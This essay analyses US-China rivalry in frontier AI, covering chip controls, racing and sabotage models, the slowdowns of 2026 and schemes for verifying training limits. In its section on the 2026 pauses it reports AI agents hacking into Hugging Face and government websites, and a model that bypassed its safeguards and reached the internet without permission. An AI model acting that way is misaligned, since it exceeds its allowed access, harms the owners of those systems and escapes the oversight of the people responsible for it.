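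AI now does much of the engineering in AI research but makes few of the decisions about what to try, though that may be changing. The Rundown AI reports that when OpenAI's researchers were asked about a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. AI could speed up research tenfold within a few years, but the best outside measurement so far is about twofold.

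### From a better model to a stronger army

Amodei warns that a Chinese lead could allow military domination of democracies, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard objects that drones do not appear because a model scores higher on a test, and lists much of the work in between. In a war over Taiwan, a lead in models would have to pass through these steps:

1. The model helps engineers write control software small enough to run on the drone's own chip, since jamming can cut its link to a data centre.
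2. Engineers test the software against real jamming, bad weather and decoys.
3. Factories build hundreds of thousands of drones, which need motors, magnets and batteries.
4. The army trains units to use them and ships them to the front with spare parts.
5. The enemy changes its defences, and the engineers start again.

Frontier AI helps most with the first step, and somewhat with the second and fifth. The other steps can be slow. In 2023 the Pentagon began its Replicator programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous machines within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. China makes most of the world's small drones and their parts. Amodei's example is therefore better as a warning about China than as a reason to expect American dominance, because China has the factories to make more use of the same lead in software.

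Hacking needs far fewer steps. A government that has the model, enough compute and a way into the target can attack within days, so a lead of a few months could matter a great deal. On economic power, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI agents turn capital into labour, so a country's strength will depend on how good its models are and how many chips it has to run them. By that measure, the compute gap matters more than the lag between the two countries' models.

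### Ding's case for spreading technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that great powers rise by inventing things first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) he studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which can improve almost every industry but take decades to do so. He argues that the countries that gain most spread such a technology widely by training many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant scientists.

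Ding examines three industrial revolutions. In the first, France had excellent scientists, but Britain had many mechanics who could build and repair iron machinery. In the second, Germany led the world in chemicals, but American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries, and the United States became the leading economy. In the third, Japanese firms did so well in memory chips and consumer electronics that many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. But American businesses put computers to wider use, helped by universities that had trained more software engineers.

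If AI follows this pattern, a few months' lead at the frontier will matter less than how many hospitals, factories and offices use it well. Ding has also argued that China has a weaker record of adopting technology than of inventing it, so its official targets for AI adoption don't guarantee success.

The pattern may not hold for AI, for two reasons. First, it rests on only three cases, all about productivity, and armies can gain from an invention long before it spreads through the economy. Second, and more important, people had to train electricians and redesign factories to use electricity. Advanced AI may be able to do much of the equivalent work itself, which would shorten the decades that Ding's theory relies on. His history is good evidence against a decisive lead for AI roughly as capable as today's, but weaker evidence about AI that can replace most engineers.

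### Is China racing for the same thing?

The Chinese government mostly talks about uses for AI. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications, and the AI Plus programme sets targets for adoption. Government planners do mention general AI, but as one aim among many.

The heads of China's laboratories sound more like their American rivals. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his goal is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most mental work. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further, calling general AI a certainty and superintelligence, or AI that far surpasses people, the ultimate goal. Alibaba had already promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about 53 billion dollars, on AI and cloud computing over three years. The American companies Amazon, Microsoft, Google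 and Meta together invested roughly 400 billion dollars in 2025, mostly in data centres.

The Chinese government's behaviour suggests that it does not expect a decisive moment soon. If it thought the winner would emerge in two years, it would probably not have left hundreds of thousands of H200 chips in Hong Kong while its best laboratories were short of compute. Beijing may be wrong about the pace, and it can change its mind. In July 2017, 16 months after Google's AlphaGo program beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, the State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The state has not yet joined its laboratories' race to build the most powerful AI, but it could do so quickly if it saw an American breakthrough.

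### Would a rival sabotage the leader?

Hendrycks and colleagues think that no country could reach a strategic monopoly without interference from its rivals. If one state came close, its rivals would fear that it might either succeed and dominate them or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, so they would disable the project before it finished. Knowing this, each state would hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe that it already describes the situation between the superpowers.

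A state would begin with spying and then try covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run so that the model turns out badly and its makers don't know why. It would then move to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort against the project itself, missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that hiding the project would be difficult because an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build and spies could still get inside. They want governments to agree on what would provoke an attack, put large data centres far from cities and let each other inspect them.

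*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that mutual sabotage may arise by default, but points out that it is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and disrupt it. The first condition looks hard to meet. METR works with the laboratories but still couldn't measure one model's abilities reliably, so a foreign spy would struggle to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Sabotage also works best during training, because afterwards the owner can copy the weights to other sites.

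*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that an attack on a data centre could start a war, and that if laboratories became secure enough to keep out hackers, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. The United States and Israel used the Stuxnet computer worm to wreck Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but this precedent offers little reassurance. The attack only delayed Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

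The threat of sabotage can deter only if rivals believe that a decisive lead is near. OpenAI has announced a date for its automated researcher, and there is no public sign that Beijing has tried to stop it. Covert attacks might stay secret, but the lack of any sign fits China's other behaviour. The threat may become real later, probably when either government decides that Amodei is right about a decisive lead.

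### What each policy needs to be true

Anthropic's case for acting immediately depends most on the assumption that a lead would be decisive. Without that assumption, its arguments about hackers, soldiers and police still support controls, but they don't show that the next two years are a last chance to act. Amodei's position also changed during the autumn, and in November he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which could make a lead permanent. If American companies obeyed such limits, the controls would mainly serve to stop a Chinese laboratory from achieving it first.

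Huang's argument holds only if AI progress is gradual and Chinese developers come to depend on American chips. Beijing is working to prevent that dependence. Sacks's emphasis on market share sounds like Ding's theory, but Ding is mainly concerned with how widely a country uses a technology at home, which doesn't require Nvidia to sell anything in China.

The case for controls on chipmaking tools depends much less on whether a lead in frontier AI would be decisive. In a short race, the controls stop China from adding compute in time. In a long one, they limit how many copies of a model it can run for some years. Spalding's proposal for complete separation doesn't depend on a decisive lead at all, because he bases it on the Party's intentions.

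Nobody can yet show which view is correct, so it matters which mistakes Washington could undo. Washington can withhold a chip today and still license it next year, but it can't recall one that has already been sold. Huang would answer that a lost market is just as hard to recover. That would be a strong reply if Beijing were willing to leave the market open.

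## Does rivalry with China speed up frontier AI development?

Anyone who believes a lead in frontier AI might be decisive has a reason to hurry and to skimp on safety work. American laboratories are hurrying, and they and their allies in Washington often cite China as the reason. But the laboratories also compete with one another for customers, investors and staff, and would do so even if China had no AI industry. Which rivalry sets the pace matters because Congress could restrain competition among American laboratories without China's agreement.

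### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, reduced such a race to a few lines of algebra. Each team has a fixed ability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster. Each team's payoff is:

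- 1 if it wins and its AI is safe;
- 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI is safe;
- 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it.

The letter e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's ability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the follower can win only by cutting its own level to just below s − d. That gamble is worth about s − d to the follower. Hanging back is worth s(1 − e), since the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower then gets 1 − e. The gamble is the better choice when

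s − d > s(1 − e), or s > d ÷ e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to d ÷ e without tempting the follower to gamble. If d is larger than e, the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

| Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70 per cent |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40 per cent |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40 per cent |
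| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | none |

Doubling the lead reduces the risk as much as halving the enmity. Chip controls may increase both. If they doubled the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 but also doubled the enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk would stay at 40 per cent. Chip controls make this race safer only if they increase the lead by a larger factor than they increase the enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the follower's appears in the inequality. Here the follower is China, so the enmity that matters is how much Chinese officials and engineers would hate to see an American laboratory win. Beijing's reaction to Amodei's September plan, which Stan reports under the headline of a "Cold War script", suggests that asking for tighter chip controls doesn't reduce that enmity.

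Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's abilities. For two teams with maximum enmity, whose abilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent if nobody knows any team's ability and 67 per cent if everybody knows every team's. With five teams and full information, it is 83 per cent. A leader has more reason to cut corners when it can see a rival close behind. Something similar happened in July, when Kimi K3's test scores gave David Sacks an argument for lighter regulation in the United States.

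The percentages are only illustrations. The model assumes a single race in which the winner takes everything, whereas laboratories release new AI systems every few months and see one another's accidents. If AI develops gradually, as Jensen Huang expects, a laboratory loses little by coming second, which corresponds to a low e, and even a narrow lead leaves room for caution.

In the model, the leader worries about whoever is second, and in frontier AI that is usually another American company. Amodei says that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and, as *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) recounts, rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If the nearest American rival is three months behind and the nearest Chinese one is nine, the Chinese laboratory limits the leader's caution more only if the enmity between it and the leader is over three times as great.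 That is possible, because a Google engineer can accept a victory for OpenAI, while an official in Beijing may see it as a national defeat. The model can't settle which rivalry matters more, but there is a fair amount of evidence from what governments and companies have done.

### The China argument in Washington

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI, which had required the largest developers to share safety-test results with the government. That July the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, with an introduction by Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio that compared the contest to the space race. Most of the plan is about speed. It told officials to speed up permits for data centres, remove federal rules that slowed AI, and consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether to give it AI funding. The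 plan also asked CAISI to test frontier models for national-security risks and called for research on controlling AI systems, so it didn't treat safety and competition as simple opposites.

The longest fight has been over state laws. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz championed the ban, arguing that America had to beat China, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In November Trump warned that China would easily catch up if fifty states each wrote their own rules. Congress left the measure out of its defence bill, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In 2026 the White House proposed legislation that would override state laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry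 in a database of AI laws. Congress hasn't passed it.

The argument has thus been more effective at stopping new federal rules than at removing existing state ones. It's hard to say how much this has sped up development. California's law of September 2025, the best known of those that survived, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which takes lawyers' time but hardly delays a training run. Faster permits matter more, though data centres take years to build. The argument has probably had its largest effect by keeping Congress from writing new laws, such as a requirement to test a model before training a stronger one.

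Rivalry with China has not always led Washington to speed up AI development. In June 2026, the Commerce Department took Anthropic's two best models off the market for 19 days, although the company was ahead of every Chinese competitor.

### Lobbying and escape clauses

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new federal agency should license the most powerful models. Two years later, at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said that requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". Between the two hearings, Chinese laboratories had become serious competitors, but so had several American ones, and OpenAI had far more revenue to lose.

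OpenAI had also cited competition with China in its March 2025 advice to the White House on the Action Plan. It argued that the AI race was effectively over if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while American developers had to respect copyright, and it asked for federal relief from state AI laws. That August, the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. Its organisers said that strict state laws would help China win.

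Anthropic uses China to argue for chip controls, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, asks Congress not to override state AI laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework it proposes. OpenAI and Anthropic describe the same Chinese threat but draw opposite conclusions about regulation. Each position suits the company's own business, since OpenAI would face fewer rules and Anthropic's competitors would get fewer chips. That doesn't prove either company was insincere, but the threat alone doesn't settle whether American laboratories need looser rules.

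The laboratories' own safety rules also take rivals into account. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar provision in a footnote. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell short, partly because rivals would carry on. Google DeepMind says that protecting its models does much less good if the rest of the industry doesn't do the same.

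One company's precautions achieve less when a careless rival is already selling an equally dangerous model. But if every laboratory reserves the right to match the least careful one, a single careless laboratory can lower everyone's standards. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a ratchet, in which each team cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others until the danger may be very high. None of the clauses mentions China, and a release by xAI in California could trigger them as easily as one by DeepSeek in Hangzhou.

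### Racing the company across town

The present race began in San Francisco when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google's managers declared a "code red" and announced their own chatbot within ten weeks. No Chinese laboratory was close to either. In May 2024 OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model the day before Google's annual developer conference, and employees later told the *Washington Post* that the company had squeezed the safety tests into about a week. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers days for work that had once taken months, and its sources named Meta, Google and xAI as rivals.

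In one clear case, a Chinese laboratory hurried an American one. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Altman wrote that it was "invigorating" to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Four days after his post, the company released o3-mini, a reasoning model, and made it free to use. OpenAI had said in December that the model would come out around the end of January, so R1 can't have advanced the release by more than days, though DeepSeek may explain why it was free. Any cheap competitor would have had the same effect. OpenAI was trying to keep its customers, and it would have had to respond to an equally good model from a French company.

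By the autumn of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a few companies competing for market share and investors' cash, and thinks this contest is likely to produce the worst outcomes. He believes Amodei's fears are genuine but notes that they didn't delay Anthropic's share sale. Amodei himself blamed commercial incentives for a possible "race to the bottom" in his September essay. That month Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused them in a post of racing straight to superintelligence. Mok (2026), who reproduces the post in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, thinks the wider argument was as much about competition with China and deadlock in Washington as about the two companies.

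Companies also watch each other when they consider slowing down. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would mostly hand leadership to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. In August it said that its safeguards were good enough to carry on, and OpenAI announced a pause a few days later. Axios wrote that OpenAI had "blinked first", which suggests that the industry sees pausing for safety as backing down.

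### The slowdowns of 2026

American laboratories slowed down several times between August and November without any promise from China.

| Announced | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of that kind | Until smaller tests gave enough evidence of safe behaviour |
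| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Until it met the company's safety standard |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next generation of models | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to make later ones more capable | 14 days after training |

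OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the August pause, and it does not mention China. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an upcoming model called Astra showed signs of reaching the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's rules classify as critical. OpenAI says its caution brought "great cost and delays" to its research and estimates that monitoring took up roughly 20 per cent of the computing it covered. This roughly matches the trade of speed for safety in the racing model, and it is a significant burden for a company short of compute.

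The September pause came after a model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent at completing tasks and "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

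These pauses are hard to reconcile with the racing model. OpenAI had almost no lead over Anthropic or Google, so under the model's formula it should have taken almost no precautions. The most likely explanation is that a misbehaving AI hurts its owner long before anyone wins the race. Hacked government websites bring investigations, lawsuits and nervous customers. Armstrong and colleagues allow for only one disaster, at the end of the race. The earlier harms should make real laboratories more careful than the model's teams about accidents that outsiders can see, but they give laboratories much less reason to worry about a fault that stays hidden until an AI is powerful.

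The pauses set OpenAI back less than their names suggest, because researchers moved other projects onto most of the chips that the August restrictions freed. Moonshot did gain some ground that autumn, when Kimi K3.1 Pro briefly passed GPT-6 Astra, but newer American models soon moved ahead again.

Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, though no accident had forced it to. Amodei said the company would use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its behaviour, and that he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. He called six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are so close (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The delay uses up between a sixth and a third of the four-to-eight-month lead over China. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until it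 could better detect misuse, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

The 14-day wait is a smaller sacrifice. Safety researchers may use a new model at once, and everyone else can go on using its predecessor. If the new model would make research k times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days sets the work back by

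w × (1 − 1 ÷ k) days

Waiting two weeks to use a new model that speeds research up by a fifth delays research by about two days. Even if the model doubled the pace, the delay would be a week. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which in the same two cases would delay research by between 10 and 45 days for each new model.

Investors didn't seem to mind the announcement. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day. One morning's price is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been public for less than two weeks, but it suggests a modest delay needn't be a commercial disaster. Not all competitors joined in. Google DeepMind had said the day before that AI's work on improving itself explained the leap in its latest Gemini model.

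On 29 September, between the OpenAI and Anthropic slowdowns, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to four layers of checks on frontier models:

1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems.
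2. An internal team that confirms the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An outside auditor who tests the same thing independently.
4. A committee of independent directors who receive all the reports.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties, and none of the four layers limits the speed of AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as settled. On the same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began to hack outside systems, which is a good reason to doubt that companies' own controls will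 be enough.

Still, the accord shows that fierce American competitors can accept common safety rules while China accepts none. The White House did not make their signatures conditional on Beijing's. China isn't wholly to blame for the rules being weak, since a laboratory could accept outside auditors and board committees without losing its lead.

### Is China an excuse?

Technology companies were using this argument well before ChatGPT. In April 2018 a photographer took a picture of Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing. They included a prepared reply to any proposal to break up Facebook, which was that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies.

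Guancha's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), an article on a nationalist news site in Shanghai, complains that Americans bring up China whether they want to slow AI down or speed it up. It cites Amodei, who would slow down only as far as the American lead allows, and Trump, who opposes slowing down because of that same lead. The site has an obvious interest in making American fears look foolish, but it is right that Americans cite China on both sides, so that argument can't be what decides between them.

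Sacks makes a related point from the other side of American politics. Guancha quotes him as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic are free to slow down by themselves if they think their models are dangerous, and that giving up some performance for reliability would be a good trade. The pauses that followed partly proved him right. Winning an AI race would do a government little good if it couldn't control the result, and Bauschard asks why Americans should expect to control an AI powerful enough to make every other source of national strength irrelevant.

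A race can also continue after the original rival is no longer a threat. Scientists on the Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. In November 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that the German effort had barely started. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the project soon afterwards for reasons of conscience, the only scientist known to have done so. The others continued because the work was well under way, they saw a new enemy emerging, and they wanted to solve the problem. If Chinese AI faltered, the laboratories in San Francisco would still compete with one another, and several would still answer to shareholders.

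Defenders of the China argument can fairly reply that it is about how far all American laboratories could slow down together, and explains little about why any one of them hurries today. Even Bauschard grants that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. Amodei adds that authoritarian states must not be first to build powerful AI, and that companies can't legally agree among themselves on every measure that would slow the race. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back a product, so a company that wants its rivals to wait too needs the government's help.

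That reply is sound. American laboratories set one another's pace from month to month, and a federal law could slow them all equally, so that none lost customers to another. The China argument does harm because fear of China has made such a law harder to pass. Yet the limits Amodei proposes would delay American laboratories by much less than their lead over China, at least for now. Delays of 10 to 45 days per model would add up over several generations, so Congress would need to monitor the gap. But it could try a waiting period without Beijing's consent, and repeal it if Chinese laboratories caught up.

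OpenAI's position has moved in the same direction. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September that he hoped the industry would slow down (Kahn (2026), *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). That month OpenAI promised to work on common standards with other laboratories "with or without government support", and to seek international rules on when development should slow or stop. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should be allowed to surpass human intelligence. China's models were closer to the frontier by then than when Altman told senators that prior approval would be disastrous. The main change since he spoke to the senators was that OpenAI's own agents had begun breaking into other people's computers.

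## Could the two governments agree to limits?

Without China's agreement, Congress could still make American laboratories wait a few weeks between models. A limit lasting years would need that agreement, because Chinese laboratories would otherwise overtake American ones. Some researchers think the United States should want such a deal out of self-interest, because they believe the race threatens the country more than losing it would.

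### The case against racing at all

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who study AI governance, argue against this in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They accept its assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and act rationally. If so, they argue, a government that saw its rival about to win would have reason to attack first. They add that a laboratory in a hurry would be more likely to lose control of what it built, and that if it kept control, the few people in command of the system would have enough power to end democracy at home.

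Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments face a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. The difference lies in what a government gains by racing while its rival holds back. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a superintelligence under control is worth 6 to a lone winner, that a hurried winner has an even chance of losing control and getting nothing, and that Washington values the outcomes like this:

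| | Beijing holds back | Beijing races |
|---|---|---|
| Washington holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Washington races | 3 | 1 |

If p is the probability that Beijing holds back, restraint is better for Washington when

4p > 3p + (1 − p), or p > ½

Washington should therefore hold back if it is more than half sure that Beijing will too, and inspections would help by raising p. But if the chance of losing control is only one in four, racing alone is worth 6 × 0.75 = 4.5, which is more than mutual restraint is worth, so Washington does better by racing whatever Beijing does. With these values, restraint can be the better choice only if the risk of losing control is above one in three. The argument is sound, but it can persuade only a government that takes loss of control seriously. Trump has called such fears a "hoax", according to *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a Reuters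 story published by KSL.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning who now runs a nonprofit that tries to build safer AI, has argued since 2024 that an AI beyond human control would be a loss for every country, whoever built it. Washington and Beijing therefore have the same kind of reason to cooperate as they have to avoid nuclear war. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that the goal was AI that "demonstrably remains under our control" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Some leading Chinese scientists agree with him. In March 2024 Bengio met several of them in Beijing, including Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, and they signed a joint list of red lines. One was that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

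In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argues that American executives and officials described a contest with China for superintelligence when there was little evidence that the Chinese government had entered one. He worries that Beijing will believe them and join in. Americans have made a similar mistake before. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, but Kennedy's government went on to order a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up.

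Ó hÉigeartaigh's point applies more to the Chinese government than to Chinese laboratories, because the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba say openly that they aim to build general AI or something more advanced.

### Talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, now at Anthropic, helped lead the American side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese protested against American restrictions, and the two delegations issued no joint statement. The talks did not resume under Biden. Each government supported the other's UN resolution on AI in 2024, but neither resolution is binding.

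On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a small shift for Xi, because two months earlier China had declined to endorse a declaration on military AI with similar language, which about 60 countries supported in Seoul. The two leaders did not define control, so a commander who has six minutes to act on an AI system's warning of an attack would technically meet their standard.

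Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) credits the visit with bringing AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think-tank, found few major new deals and an unchanged rivalry. According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters reported plans for official AI talks on 21 July, and Chinese commentators took the American interest as a sign that Washington feared it was losing.

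Bessent, the trade representative Jamieson Greer and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held the talks in New York on 20 September. Two days earlier, CNN had reported that during the war with Iran an American military analyst used a chatbot that produced a report of a Chinese cargo ship carrying nuclear-weapon parts to Iran. According to CNN, aircraft had already taken off to intercept the ship when a senior analyst saw that the report was baseless. The Pentagon would not comment. Wang Zhiyuan's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, suggests from the dates that CNN's story led to the agreement that followed. The story can't have started the dialogue, which officials had been planning since July, but the incident is a good example of what an alert line is for. Wang adds that Greer kept chip controls off the agenda.

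After their Washington summit, Trump and Xi announced that their governments had set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and had agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the American and Chinese statements, which match closely. The White House said that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still calls it AI. Neither government explained what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that they also left open what each would tell the other. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two governments separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

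Trump immediately began to play down the agreement. On 26 September he said he "would rather not integrate" with China on AI, because a country that is leading does not open up, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Three days later he said that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). These statements are compatible with an alert line, which does not govern AI, but they rule out joint limits for as long as the president holds to them.

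In November Bessent still had plans for the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington had announced its rule on remote access, and the accounts of what they agreed on AI differ:

- Bessent said they agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI.
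- Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- The official Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has Xi urging the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it lists no agreement on AI.

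The two governments announced no limit on chips, training or the pace of development. On the same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation of superintelligence. In a Caixin opinion piece of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri still described the next round of the dialogue as set for that month. He wants it to move on to what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system, because an alert helps only after something has gone wrong.

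### What inspectors could check

A limit on AI development is worth little unless each government can tell whether the other is keeping to it. The biggest training runs are the easiest to detect, because they need so much electricity. Take a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, Epoch AI's rough figure for Grok 4, spread over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run cluster might achieve 40 per cent of that:

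5 × 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 145,000 chips

Each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so the cluster draws roughly 200 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can photograph the substations and cooling equipment that a cluster this size needs. DeepSeek's V3 training run used 2,048 chips and would have drawn about 3 megawatts, and the building that housed it would look like an ordinary warehouse from above.

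Better training methods will shrink the training runs that satellites can now detect. If these methods cut the compute needed for a given ability fourfold a year, as Amodei guesses, a model that takes 200 megawatts to train today would take about 3 megawatts in three years. A fixed limit would soon stop restricting such models. The two governments would have to keep lowering it, and at some point satellites would no longer be enough to check compliance.

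Counting chips would help verify limits on smaller training runs, since few factories can make the chips and inspectors could monitor what leaves them. Counting the chips China already has would be much harder. Epoch AI estimates that China had between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of smuggled compute at the end of 2025, and the gap between those figures is enough for nine training runs the size of Grok 4's. An honest Chinese declaration would have to include chips that were obtained illegally, so Washington might first have to promise not to punish anyone for what they declared. This is a drawback of relying on export controls that smugglers can evade, because the location of a chip bought openly is known.

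Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check the training itself in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after an early language model:

1. Each chip now and then stores a fingerprint of the weights it is working on.
2. Inspectors pick chips at random and collect the fingerprints.
3. The developer hands over a record of the training that accounts for them.
4. Inspectors rerun random stretches of that record to see whether the results match.

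The inspectors would need to check only a small sample of chips. If a tenth of a site's chips were doing forbidden work, a random sample of 44 would include at least one of them 99 per cent of the time, since 0.9^44 is about 0.01. But the method requires chips whose owners can't tamper with the fingerprints, and Chinese officials would suspect that any such feature was a back door. In July 2025 they summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

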